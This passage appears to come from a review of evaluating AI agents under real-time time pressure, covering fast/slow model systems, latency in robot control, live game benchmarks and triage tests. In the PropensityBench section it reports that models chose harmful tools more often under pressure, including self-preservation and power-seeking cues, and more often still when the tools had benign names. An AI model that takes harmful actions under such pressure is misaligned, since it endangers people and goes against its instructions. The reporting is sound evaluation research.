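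As the tick shrinks from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens, AgileThinker's average score falls from 0.90 to 0.58, while R1 alone drops almost to zero. From the easy to the hard level, it falls from 0.88 to 0.50, while V3 alone drops to 0.15. At the mildest settings a single model does slightly better, R1 with the longest tick and V3 on the easy level. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning on or off, shows the same pattern more clearly. These are averages over the three games on hard levels:

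| Tokens per tick | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.42 | **0.81** | 0.77 |
| 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.44 | **0.74** |
| 8,000 | 0.42 | 0.06 | **0.55** |
| 4,000 | **0.42** | 0.00 | 0.39 |

AgileThinker, which combines the fast and slow models, does best at intermediate tick lengths. With a long tick the slow model can manage alone, and with a very short one it has written too little to help. The differences at the two ends are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the claim that AgileThinker always does better.

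The system also needs tuning. V3 does best with about 5,000 tokens of each 8,000-token tick in Freeway but about 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked, and 500 is too few in all three. The system also needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast model could read only the finished plan. On medium Freeway with 8,000-token ticks, the system then scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the planning agent, a much smaller gain than with DeepSeek.

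### Passing numbers instead of text

In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether the fast model needs to read text. Their fast model has 9 billion parameters and acts about 15 times a second in Atari games. Their slow model has 8 billion parameters and produces new advice about once a second, so the fast model uses each piece of advice for about 15 actions.

In one version, the fast model reads the advice as text. In the other, a small network converts the slow model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, into eight vectors and places them in front of the fast model's input. This network learned to make the fast model choose the same actions as it did when it read the text. The scores are averages over 12 episodes:

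| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With vectors | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | **628** | 319 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | **608** | 25 |
| River Raid | **994** | 639 | 566 | 452 |
| Seaquest | 57 | **143** | 125 | 138 |
| Q*bert | 65 | **185** | 146 | 125 |
| Enduro | **4** | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Space Invaders | 135 | **162** | 142 | 142 |

The vectors are significantly better than text in the first two games, and the differences in the other five are not statistically significant. Using both at once never helps significantly and seriously hurts performance in Road Runner. The fast model's score of zero in that game exaggerates the benefit, because it came from a brittle action selector that kept choosing to do nothing. When Li and Shi retrained the selector, all three versions tied.

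In River Raid, the fast model did better without any advice. In a driving simulator, replacing the vectors with zeros or random numbers made no difference. Across the seven games and the driving task, the vectors tended to help where text helped, with a correlation of 0.93. This is partly because the vectors were learned from the text version.

The vectors change by only 3% to 8% from one piece of advice to the next and mostly encode which game is being played, so they may work more like standing advice about the game than a fresh analysis of each position. Old analysis can hurt performance. When the fast model also read the two previous pieces of text advice, it scored zero in every episode of Road Runner.

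### Thinking between games

If the useful advice holds for a whole game, the slow model can give it before the game starts. Pan and colleagues do this with a method called TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement), in which GPT-6.1-sol teaches Jev. For each type of game, a round has four steps:

1. Jev plays ten feedback tasks live, and the harness records its observations, answers, delays and results.
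2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures and tries other moves from saved positions, with the game paused or slowed down.
3. It drafts short instructions, Jev tries them at live speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises them.
4. Jev plays ten separate validation tasks with the final version. The new instructions replace the old ones only if the average score is strictly higher.

The next round starts from Jev's remaining failures. Typical instructions are to release the jump button before jumping again in Mario and to keep an escape route open in Snake. Jev's weights don't change, and the teacher takes no part in the test games.

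After two rounds, Jev's live average on the test tasks rises from 13.51 to 24.19:

| Game | Live, original instructions | Live, after TORSI | Paused, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 21.78 | 25.02 | 29.31 |
| Snake | 14.98 | 26.59 | 39.65 |
| Tetris | 17.73 | 27.77 | 26.65 |
| Temple | 10.86 | 24.90 | 25.70 |
| River | 8.63 | 24.87 | 41.59 |
| Bird | 7.07 | 16.00 | 6.93 |
| Average | 13.51 | 24.19 | 28.3 |

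With better instructions, Jev does almost as well in live play as it did with pauses and the original instructions. In Bird, pausing the game didn't change the score, but the better instructions more than doubled it. Jev's low score there came from poor choices that it could avoid with better instructions.

The teacher's practice and the student's practice both seem to matter. After one round, the average is 13.08 if the teacher only reads the records, 14.14 if only the teacher practises, 13.07 if only the student does, and 19.35 if both do. But the variants didn't get equal amounts of practice, so some of the gain may come from more practice rather than from combining the two kinds.

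The validation rule rejected the second round's instructions for Mario and Temple, but ten tasks are a small sample, so the rule can make mistakes. In the variant without practice, it accepted new instructions for Temple that scored 4.48 against 3.65 in validation but lowered the test score from 10.86 to 4.17.

The same instructions also helped other models. StartLux 4B's score rose from 12.22 to 25.05, though about four fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in Tetris and Temple. The method requires saved positions or restartable environments, which physical settings often lack.

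### Moving while computing the next movement

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that if a robot stops while its model computes the next short sequence of actions, inference speed limits how often it can act.

Starting the next computation early removes the pause but can cause a different problem. If the old sequence takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath, switching halfway produces a violent jerk. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, deal with this through real-time chunking. Suppose each action lasts 20 milliseconds and an answer takes six actions' worth of time:

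1. The model starts computing a new sequence while the robot carries out the old one.
2. The robot will complete six more old actions before the answer arrives, so the method fixes those six as the start of the new sequence.
3. The model fills in the rest, staying close to the old plan at first and departing from it more freely later.
4. The robot switches to the new sequence at the seventh action.

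This is similar to the remedy in the cursor game, where the agent had to allow for the move already under way. In 480 attempts at six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle and folding laundry, an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency didn't slow progress with real-time chunking. When the robot stopped to wait instead, progress slowed steadily as latency rose. Real-time chunking was faster even after subtracting the pauses, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes.

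Most of the objects in these tasks stay still until the robot touches them, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would react to a moving object. *FASTER* (2026) criticises real-time robot methods for focusing on smooth movement and often overlooking reaction speed. Real-time chunking accounts for the pending actions but, according to *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), doesn't explicitly correct for how the robot's state changes during inference. *VLASH* (2025) adds the pending movements to the robot's current position and gives the model the resulting position. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts what the robot will observe when the new actions begin.

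Training can also prepare a model for its own delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated random delays during training, so that the model learned to continue from actions it could no longer change. In simulation, this beat the original method at delays of two or more steps. On real robots, the two performed about equally well, but the new method cut latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

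### Training with the clock running

Schneider and colleagues trained a language model to manage its reasoning time. They used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Snake and the road-crossing game Frogger, and made three changes to ordinary training:

1. The game runs on a token clock during training, so the model loses reward if it reasons for too long.
2. Each new state enters the model's context while it is still reasoning, so it can notice an approaching car and change its plan.
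3. The tick starts at 1,600 tokens and gets shorter every 40 training steps.

For a target of 50 tokens after 640 steps, the tick at step $n$ is

$$\Delta_n = 1600 \times \left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor / 16},$$

so each cut shortens it by about a fifth. The following table gives the share of reward each agent loses when the tick shrinks from 400 to 50 tokens:

| Agent | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
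|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 18% | 31% |
| Trained to answer within every tick | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in a waiting world | at least 97% | at least 97% |

An analysis of the new Frogger task shows why. At 50 tokens per tick, the agent trained in a waiting world lost every game to a collision before it could act. Its losses at all four speeds tested came from timing, never from a wrong move. The agent that had to answer within every tick lost 76% of its games through wrong moves. The agent with all three changes won 69%, lost 19% by failing to act and lost 12% through wrong moves.

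The three changes help at different game speeds. On the Snake tasks used in training, live training alone raised the score at 50 tokens per tick from 0.02 to 0.55. Adding new states during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens per tick, where the score rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Gradually shortening the tick helped more at 50 tokens, where the score rose from 0.60 to 0.85.

Schneider and colleagues set the final tick in training to the speed of the test. The 18% loss therefore appears to be a difference between agents trained for different speeds, not the loss of one agent adapting to all of them. Reading the extra observations also takes no time on the token clock.

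### Why reasoning wins in one test and loses in the other

In Schneider and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped even at 50 tokens per tick. Their agent matched or beat a version of the same model trained to act without reasoning at every speed, and its average margin on the training tasks was 33%. But on RealtimeBench, the only deliberating model came last.

Differences in latency and training explain most of the conflict. At 10 milliseconds per token, a 50-token tick lasts half a second, close to the 667-millisecond tick in RealtimeBench's Snake. But GPT-6.1-sol's median answer there takes about 21 ticks, equivalent to more than 1,000 tokens in Schneider and colleagues' world. GPT-6.1-sol also had no practice on those games at live speed. Its closest counterpart, the agent trained in a world that waited for it, also lost nearly everything.

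Model size matters too. On a real clock, a larger model that takes 40 milliseconds per token could write only 16 tokens in one tick of RealtimeBench's Snake, even without network delays.

Schneider and colleagues also compared a small model with and without reasoning, whereas GPT-6.1-sol faced a different model, Jev. Their Snake games end after five pieces of food, while RealtimeBench sets a target of 85. Their results show that brief reasoning can be worthwhile at short ticks if the model has learned when to stop, but not that the small agent would beat Jev on a real clock or that a much larger model could learn the same skill.

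AgileThinker's weak result in these tests has a similar explanation. Schneider and colleagues built it from the 4-billion-parameter model trained in an environment that waits for the model to act, and gave it at most 400 tokens per tick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgileThinker had already lost its lead at 4,000 tokens per tick.

### Comparing systems instead of models

A score obtained with one of these methods belongs to a whole system, which may include a second model, extra training or hours of practice. Some of that work happens before the episode and doesn't appear in the response latency:

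| System | Before the episode | During the episode |
|---|---|---|
| AgileThinker | Tuning the fast model's share of each tick | Two language models |
| Latent Bridge | Training an action selector and the link for each game | Models with 9 and 8 billion parameters |
| TORSI | Two rounds of practice, costing $24.39 | Jev alone |
| Real-time chunking | No extra training | One model, taking 97 ms per answer instead of 76 |
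| Schneider and colleagues' agent | 640 training steps on two H200 processors | One model with 4 billion parameters |

TORSI's preparation cost $24.39, which would pay for about 2,200 live games by Jev or 48 by GPT-6.1-sol. Jev's 60 test games cost about $0.67, so preparation accounts for nearly all the spending in the experiment. Over 100,000 games, it would be a small share of the total. Reporting the preparation and playing costs separately lets readers work out the total for their own use.

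Running two models can also affect speed. Li and Shi measured 33 milliseconds per action for the fast model alone and about 38 with the vectors, but competition for the same processor dominated the full system's running time. They say their main scores measure correct play, not optimised latency.

A fair comparison should give the alternatives similar preparation. Pan and colleagues adapted three other methods for improving Jev's instructions, which cost $21 to $27 and produced average scores of 13.22 to 16.59, although the amounts of practice weren't equal. They didn't test GPT-6.1-sol live with the new instructions or train it to answer sooner. The comparison of Jev's 24.19 with GPT-6.1-sol's 1.51 is therefore between a system prepared for the live games and a model that wasn't.

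## What do the scores say about decision quality under pressure?

People often read a live score as a measure of how well a model decides under pressure. "Pressure" may mean that the agent has little time before the world changes, that someone has told it time is short, or that the problem is hard. A test can change each of these conditions independently.

### Time pressure, urgent wording and difficulty

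Suppose a model reads that a patient will die in ten seconds without the right treatment, reasons for 20 seconds, and then chooses correctly. It gets full marks in a paused test because the patient's condition doesn't change while the model reasons. The ten-second deadline is in the prompt, but the test doesn't enforce it. The deadline may still affect the answer, for example by making the model reason less or accept a riskier treatment, but then the score measures the effect of urgent wording.

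In a live game of Snake, a model has the same time between ticks whether or not the prompt mentions the time limit. Difficulty can also vary independently of time pressure, as it did when Wen and colleagues made their games harder without changing the time between ticks.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used wording of this kind to test whether language models resort to dangerous actions. Each of its 979 scenarios gives a model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn against the harmful tool, but the safe one returns an error even when the model calls it correctly. Messages then add what Sehwag and colleagues call "operational pressure". Time is one of the six kinds, along with money, scarce resources, self-preservation, the chance to gain power, and awareness of being evaluated.

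The score measures a model's tendency to choose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure, and all six kinds of pressure made harmful choices more common. Telling a model about a deadline can therefore make harmful choices more likely, which matters when deciding whether to give it dangerous tools. But the score doesn't account for how long the model takes to choose, so it can't show whether the model decides worse when it has less time.

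Sehwag and colleagues also found that the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when they gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, even though the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings.

An experiment can separate urgent wording from time pressure by testing every combination of the two. These invented scores show why that would be useful:

| Prompt | World paused | World running |
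|---|---|---|
| No mention of time | 80 | 50 |
| "Time is short" | 74 | 62 |

The warning lowers the paused score by 6 points, perhaps because the model skips a useful check. It raises the live score by 12 points because shorter answers arrive sooner. A researcher who ran only the paused tests would conclude that urgency harms this model's decisions and would miss the improvement in live tests.

### A snake game that waits

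A benchmark's description doesn't always make clear whether the game continues while a model thinks. *SnakeBench*, a side project of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, pitted 50 language models against each other in about 2,800 games of Snake. Its announcement lists "real-time decision-making" as one of the skills it tests.

In each round, the harness prompts every model for a move, waits for all the answers, and then applies the moves simultaneously. The request that produced the first version of the program specified turns instead of an automatic timer. Simultaneous moves make the game harder because a model has to guess where its opponent will go, but there is no penalty for answering slowly.

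The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 78% of their matches against other models. In a published example, DeepSeek's snake has an apple directly below its head. The model goes through the coordinates, the other directions and the opponent's position before deciding to move down. If the game had run in real time, the snake might have passed the apple by then.

ARC Prize found that most of the models misread the board or lost track of their own snake. A paused game is a good way to find such failures of choice. The results are evidence that reasoning helped early-2025 models choose better moves. They don't show that those models could play in real time, and on RealtimeBench the ranking of a reasoning model and a decision model reversed when the games kept running while they chose their moves.

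### Splitting a live score

A live score combines the quality of an agent's choices with the effects of its latency. We can separate them by checking each action twice, once against the state the agent observed and once against the state in which the action took effect. If $N$ is the number of decisions, $q$ the share that were right for the observed state and $r$ the share that were right when applied, then

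$$\text{right actions} = N \times r = N \times (q - d), \qquad d = q - r.$$

Here $q$ is the choice quality and $d$ is the delay loss. In this invented example, both agents make the same number of decisions:

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Right for the observed state | 90 | 65 |
| Right when applied | 40 | 63 |
| Delay loss | 50 | 2 |

The slow agent chooses better but loses the live comparison by 40 to 63. Halving its delay loss would add 25 right choices, while even perfect judgement about the observed state would add at most ten. Someone who sees only the live results might try to improve its judgement instead.

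The delay loss is a net figure. Of the slow agent's 90 right choices, 52 might become wrong by the time they take effect, while two of its ten wrong choices become right, which also leaves 40 right actions. If many late actions were right by luck, the agent's success would have little to do with its reasoning.

The number of decisions can matter more than either agent's share of right actions. If the fast agent makes 1,000 decisions in the time the slow one needs for 100, it takes 630 right actions and 370 wrong ones, while the slow agent takes 40 right and 60 wrong. With a point for each right action and no penalty for mistakes, the fast agent wins by 630 points to 40. But if each mistake loses more than about 1.9 points, the slow agent scores higher because it makes fewer mistakes. Both scores are negative at that penalty, so an agent that did nothing would beat them both if inaction had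 no penalty.

Checking actions against the observed state can underrate an agent that plans for its own delay. In the cursor game, the best live rule chose its action for the square the cursor was about to reach, so the action could look wrong for the square the cursor was on. Such an agent could have a low $q$, a higher $r$ and a negative delay loss. A paused run, in which the agent knows that its action will take effect at once, gives a better measure of its choice quality.

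Live play also changes which states an agent meets. Turning too late a few times can leave a snake boxed in, where even a good player would struggle. To tell whether the agent's later mistakes come from poor judgement, a tester can save the states it reached, pause the game there and let the agent choose again. The tester also needs to know the right action, which a solver can find in a small puzzle, but a complex game may have no agreed answer.

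### Equal accuracy on single steps

System1-Arena includes both single decisions and complete episodes. For the single decisions, Chen and colleagues took recorded steps from agents' work and put 6,943 questions to each model, such as which action to take next or whether a task was complete. The models also played full episodes in 127 environments with a defined success, including web shopping, puzzles and robot control. Three of them were equally accurate on the single steps but did very differently in the episodes:

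| Model | Step accuracy | Step questions without an answer | Episode success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.8% | 0.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 0.3% | 32.9% |

Accuracy on isolated steps is therefore a poor guide to success over a whole episode. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate, since a wrong action changes everything that follows. But the three models have equal step accuracy, which alone would make their errors accumulate equally fast. For their results to differ, some models must make mistakes that are easier to recover from, or be better at the kinds of decision that come up in the episodes.

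Part of the gap arises because unanswered questions counted as wrong, and Vega and Jev left more than 13% of the step questions unanswered. On the questions they did answer, their accuracy was roughly 78%, compared with Qwen's 67.8%. They almost always answered in the full episodes, which helps explain why they did better than Qwen there, but not why Vega beat Jev.

The single steps and the episodes also test different things. The steps come from tasks on websites, phones and computer systems. The episodes take place in 127 environments, which have equal weight in the average, and 40 of these are versions of one puzzle game, *Baba Is AI*, with three episodes each.

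Most of these episodes don't measure the effect of delay, because 118 of the 127 environments pause until the next action. System1-Arena has 14 real-time environments in all, five of which report only a score. Chen and colleagues list separate results for the real-time environments only for Jev, with ten episodes in each. Jev got through a roundabout in 70% of episodes and an intersection in 30%, but it never completed the highway task or the drone course. Its average score in the Atari game Pong was −21, the worst possible.

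The appendix with these results doesn't include runs in which the same environments paused for each decision. Jev may have lost at Pong because its moves came a third of a second late, or because it chose bad moves regardless of the delay. A second set of episodes with the delay set to zero would distinguish these explanations.

### When a little thinking lowers accuracy

Chen and colleagues also tested how the amount of reasoning affects accuracy. Four models answered questions that didn't involve acting in an environment. Each wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per question, without being told its token budget. The harness then cut the same text at several points and measured the model's answer probabilities at each one.

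Very short reasoning budgets lowered accuracy. DiffusionGemma answered 69.7% of questions correctly with thinking off, but only 56.3% with 128 tokens of reasoning. Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.6 percentage points. All four models improved with longer budgets, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% with thinking off to 75.6% at 2,048 tokens.

DiffusionGemma's loss of accuracy came almost entirely from switching it to thinking mode and then forcing it to answer, rather than from the short reasoning itself. The thinking prompt with an empty thought lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points, to about 56.2%, and 128 tokens of reasoning did almost no further harm. For Gemma, the empty thought accounted for 3.6 of the 4.6 points lost.

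More reasoning also made Qwen overconfident. Its average confidence in its chosen answer rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, far more than its accuracy did. Its Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the correct answers, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Reliable confidence matters for decisions with a deadline because an agent may use its confidence to decide when to stop thinking or ask a person for help.

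### How people adapt to a time limit

People can change how they decide when they have little time. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) studied this with computer simulations and two experiments.

The simulations compared ten rules for choosing among options with several attributes. The most thorough rule multiplies the value of each attribute by its importance, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, discards every option below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains. Payne and colleagues simulated time limits by capping the number of elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values. A rule that reached the cap picked the best option so far or a random one of those still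 left.

The accuracy scale runs from 0 for a random choice to 1 for the thorough rule without a limit. With a limit of 50 operations, the thorough rule fell to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average. At that limit, elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. It covers every option early on, whereas the thorough rule may run out of operations before it reaches some of them.

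In the first experiment, 16 students made 40 choices between gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a screen, which opened when the student moved the mouse over them. Half of the choices had a limit of 15 seconds:

| | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% |
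| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The students read faster and concentrated on the most important information. They also changed strategy slightly, more often comparing the options on one outcome at a time instead of assessing each option as a whole. In the second experiment, ten students who had 25 seconds also read faster, but they showed only weak signs of concentrating on the most important information and no clear change of strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then leave out information, and change strategy only if those two steps aren't enough. This order is only a hypothesis, because the experiments had so few participants and tested different people at each time limit.

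Almost all of the drop in accuracy at 15 seconds occurred in the first 20 problems. By the second half, the students did about as well with the limit as without it. A test without practice would have recorded only their poor start. Schneider and colleagues' language model also handled short ticks after practising on them, but evaluations usually give a model no practice.

A language model on fixed hardware can't generate tokens faster when a deadline is near. It can write less, ignore minor details or use a simpler rule, but only if it knows about the limit. The students saw a clock slowly disappearing on the screen, but the models that Chen and colleagues cut off after 128 tokens had no such warning. The models' low accuracy therefore doesn't show that they are worse than people at adapting to a limit.

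The students' task was also closer to a token cap than to a live world, because the gambles stayed the same for all 15 seconds and the students could still choose when time ran out. *When time is money* is closer to a live evaluation because it studies decisions in which delay itself lowers the expected payoff. Participants in its experiments earned a lower expected payoff when their goal was accuracy than when it was to save effort. They lost more by taking longer than they gained by choosing better, which can also happen to a deliberating model in a live game.

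Other people's choices can further complicate decisions under pressure. In *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang tested whether tighter time limits lead players to use simpler decision rules in 29 games where each player's result also depends on the other's choices.

### Simulated triage and the clock

Some evaluations aim to measure an agent's values as well as its skill. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to study whether people would trust software to make decisions on which experts may disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack.

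What a triage score shows about time pressure depends on when the simulated patients get worse. They may stay the same until the software answers, get worse while it carries out a treatment but not while it computes (as with cooking times in Robotouille), or get worse during both. Slow deliberation harms a patient only in the last case, so anyone who cites an In the Moment score as evidence about decisions under time pressure needs to know which rule applied.

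Triage tests for language models often consist of a written scenario and a list of options. In an example from *DecisionFlow* (2025), the model acts as a military triage algorithm and must explain its reasoning comprehensively before giving the number of its chosen option. Another example describes two people in urgent need of help after an earthquake. The scenario's text stays the same however long the model takes to answer, so the urgency exists only in the wording.

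*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tests whether models can make medical triage decisions that reflect a given attitude, such as high or low concern for fairness or for whether a patient deserves care. One of its configurations uses self-consistency, which combines several sampled answers into one decision. The extra samples don't use up decision time in a paused test, but with a running clock they would require more time or more hardware.

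These tests can measure a model's preferences when it has time to answer. Pausing may even be the best way to measure them, because latency can't interfere. But the results don't show whether the model would express the same preferences soon enough to affect the outcome.

### When a timeout looks like a choice

Live tests of values have a different problem, because the default action can look like a decision. Suppose a model would help the patient in 90 of 100 emergencies but answers on time in only 60, and the default action is to do nothing. If its speed has nothing to do with its choice, the results are:

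| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model chose to help | 54 |
| The model chose not to help | 6 |
| No answer arrived, so nothing happened | 40 |

A scorer who looks only at the actions counts 46 failures to help. The model chose not to help in six of the 60 cases it answered, or 10%. The other 40 failures happened because the model was slow and someone had made inaction the default, so they aren't evidence that it doesn't care about the patients.

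The default can also be mistaken for other values. If the harness repeats the last action, a slow model keeps treating its first patient while others arrive. That could look like a commitment to continuity of care, one of the principles in the *DecisionFlow* prompt. In a test with harmful tools, a default of doing nothing would make a slow model look safer than it is, because some of its harmful choices would never take effect.

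*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a more precise way to describe the error by separating an emergency triage decision into two parts. One is an estimate of how likely the patient is to need emergency care, and the other is a judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. The study asks the model for the estimate and the decision in separate queries, then examines how they relate. Seven of its eight sets of prompts also state, as a ratio, how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

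If missing an emergency is $k$ times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and $p$ is the probability of an emergency, the expected costs favour referral when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A model that weights a missed emergency $k = 9$ times as heavily as an unnecessary referral should refer any patient with more than a 10% chance of needing emergency care. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance for one patient but answers too late, and the default is no referral. An analyst who takes the default for the model's decision would infer that $k$ is below about 2.3, since otherwise referral would be the better choice at 30%. The model's estimate and weighting haven't changed, but the timeout makes it appear to give missed emergencies much less weight.

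Leaving out the timeouts doesn't fully solve the problem. A deliberating model may take longest over the hardest dilemmas, so the answers that arrive on time may come mostly from easy cases. A tester can rerun the late cases with the world paused to see what the model would have chosen.

The record should also include the reason for each default action. In System1-Arena, the harness executes the same default action when a model refuses as when it gives an answer the harness can't read. But a refusal may reflect the model's values, while an unreadable answer may be only a formatting mistake.

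A hospital would be right to reject a system that misses 40 emergencies in 100, whatever the reason, because the patients go without help either way. But the reason matters when deciding what to fix. A faster server, a shorter answer format or a default of calling a nurse might solve the problem, while training the model to care more about patients would not prevent the 40 timeouts.

### What each kind of test supports

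A paired test runs the same agent from the same starting states with the world paused and with it running. Everything else stays the same, including the wording of the prompt. It supports a conclusion that neither half can support alone:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Paused, neutral wording | How good the agent's choices are when the world waits | Whether the choices would arrive in time |
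| Paused, urgent and neutral wording | Whether mentioning a deadline changes the choices | Whether having less time changes them |
| Live | How well the whole system does at that speed, with that default action | Whether a low score comes from bad choices, delay or too few decisions |
| Paired | How much the running clock changes that system's score | How much of the change comes from late actions and how much from missing ones |

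Evaluators can separate late actions from missing ones only if they record, for every decision, the observed state, the state when the action took effect, and any default actions in between. A third run can also help, in which the world pauses for each answer but the harness applies the answer five ticks late. The agent's earlier actions fill the gap, so the agent still acts at every tick, and the delay is the only difference from the paused run. The score difference between these two runs is the effect of acting late. The further drop in a live run, where the agent also takes five ticks per answer, comes mainly from acting less often.
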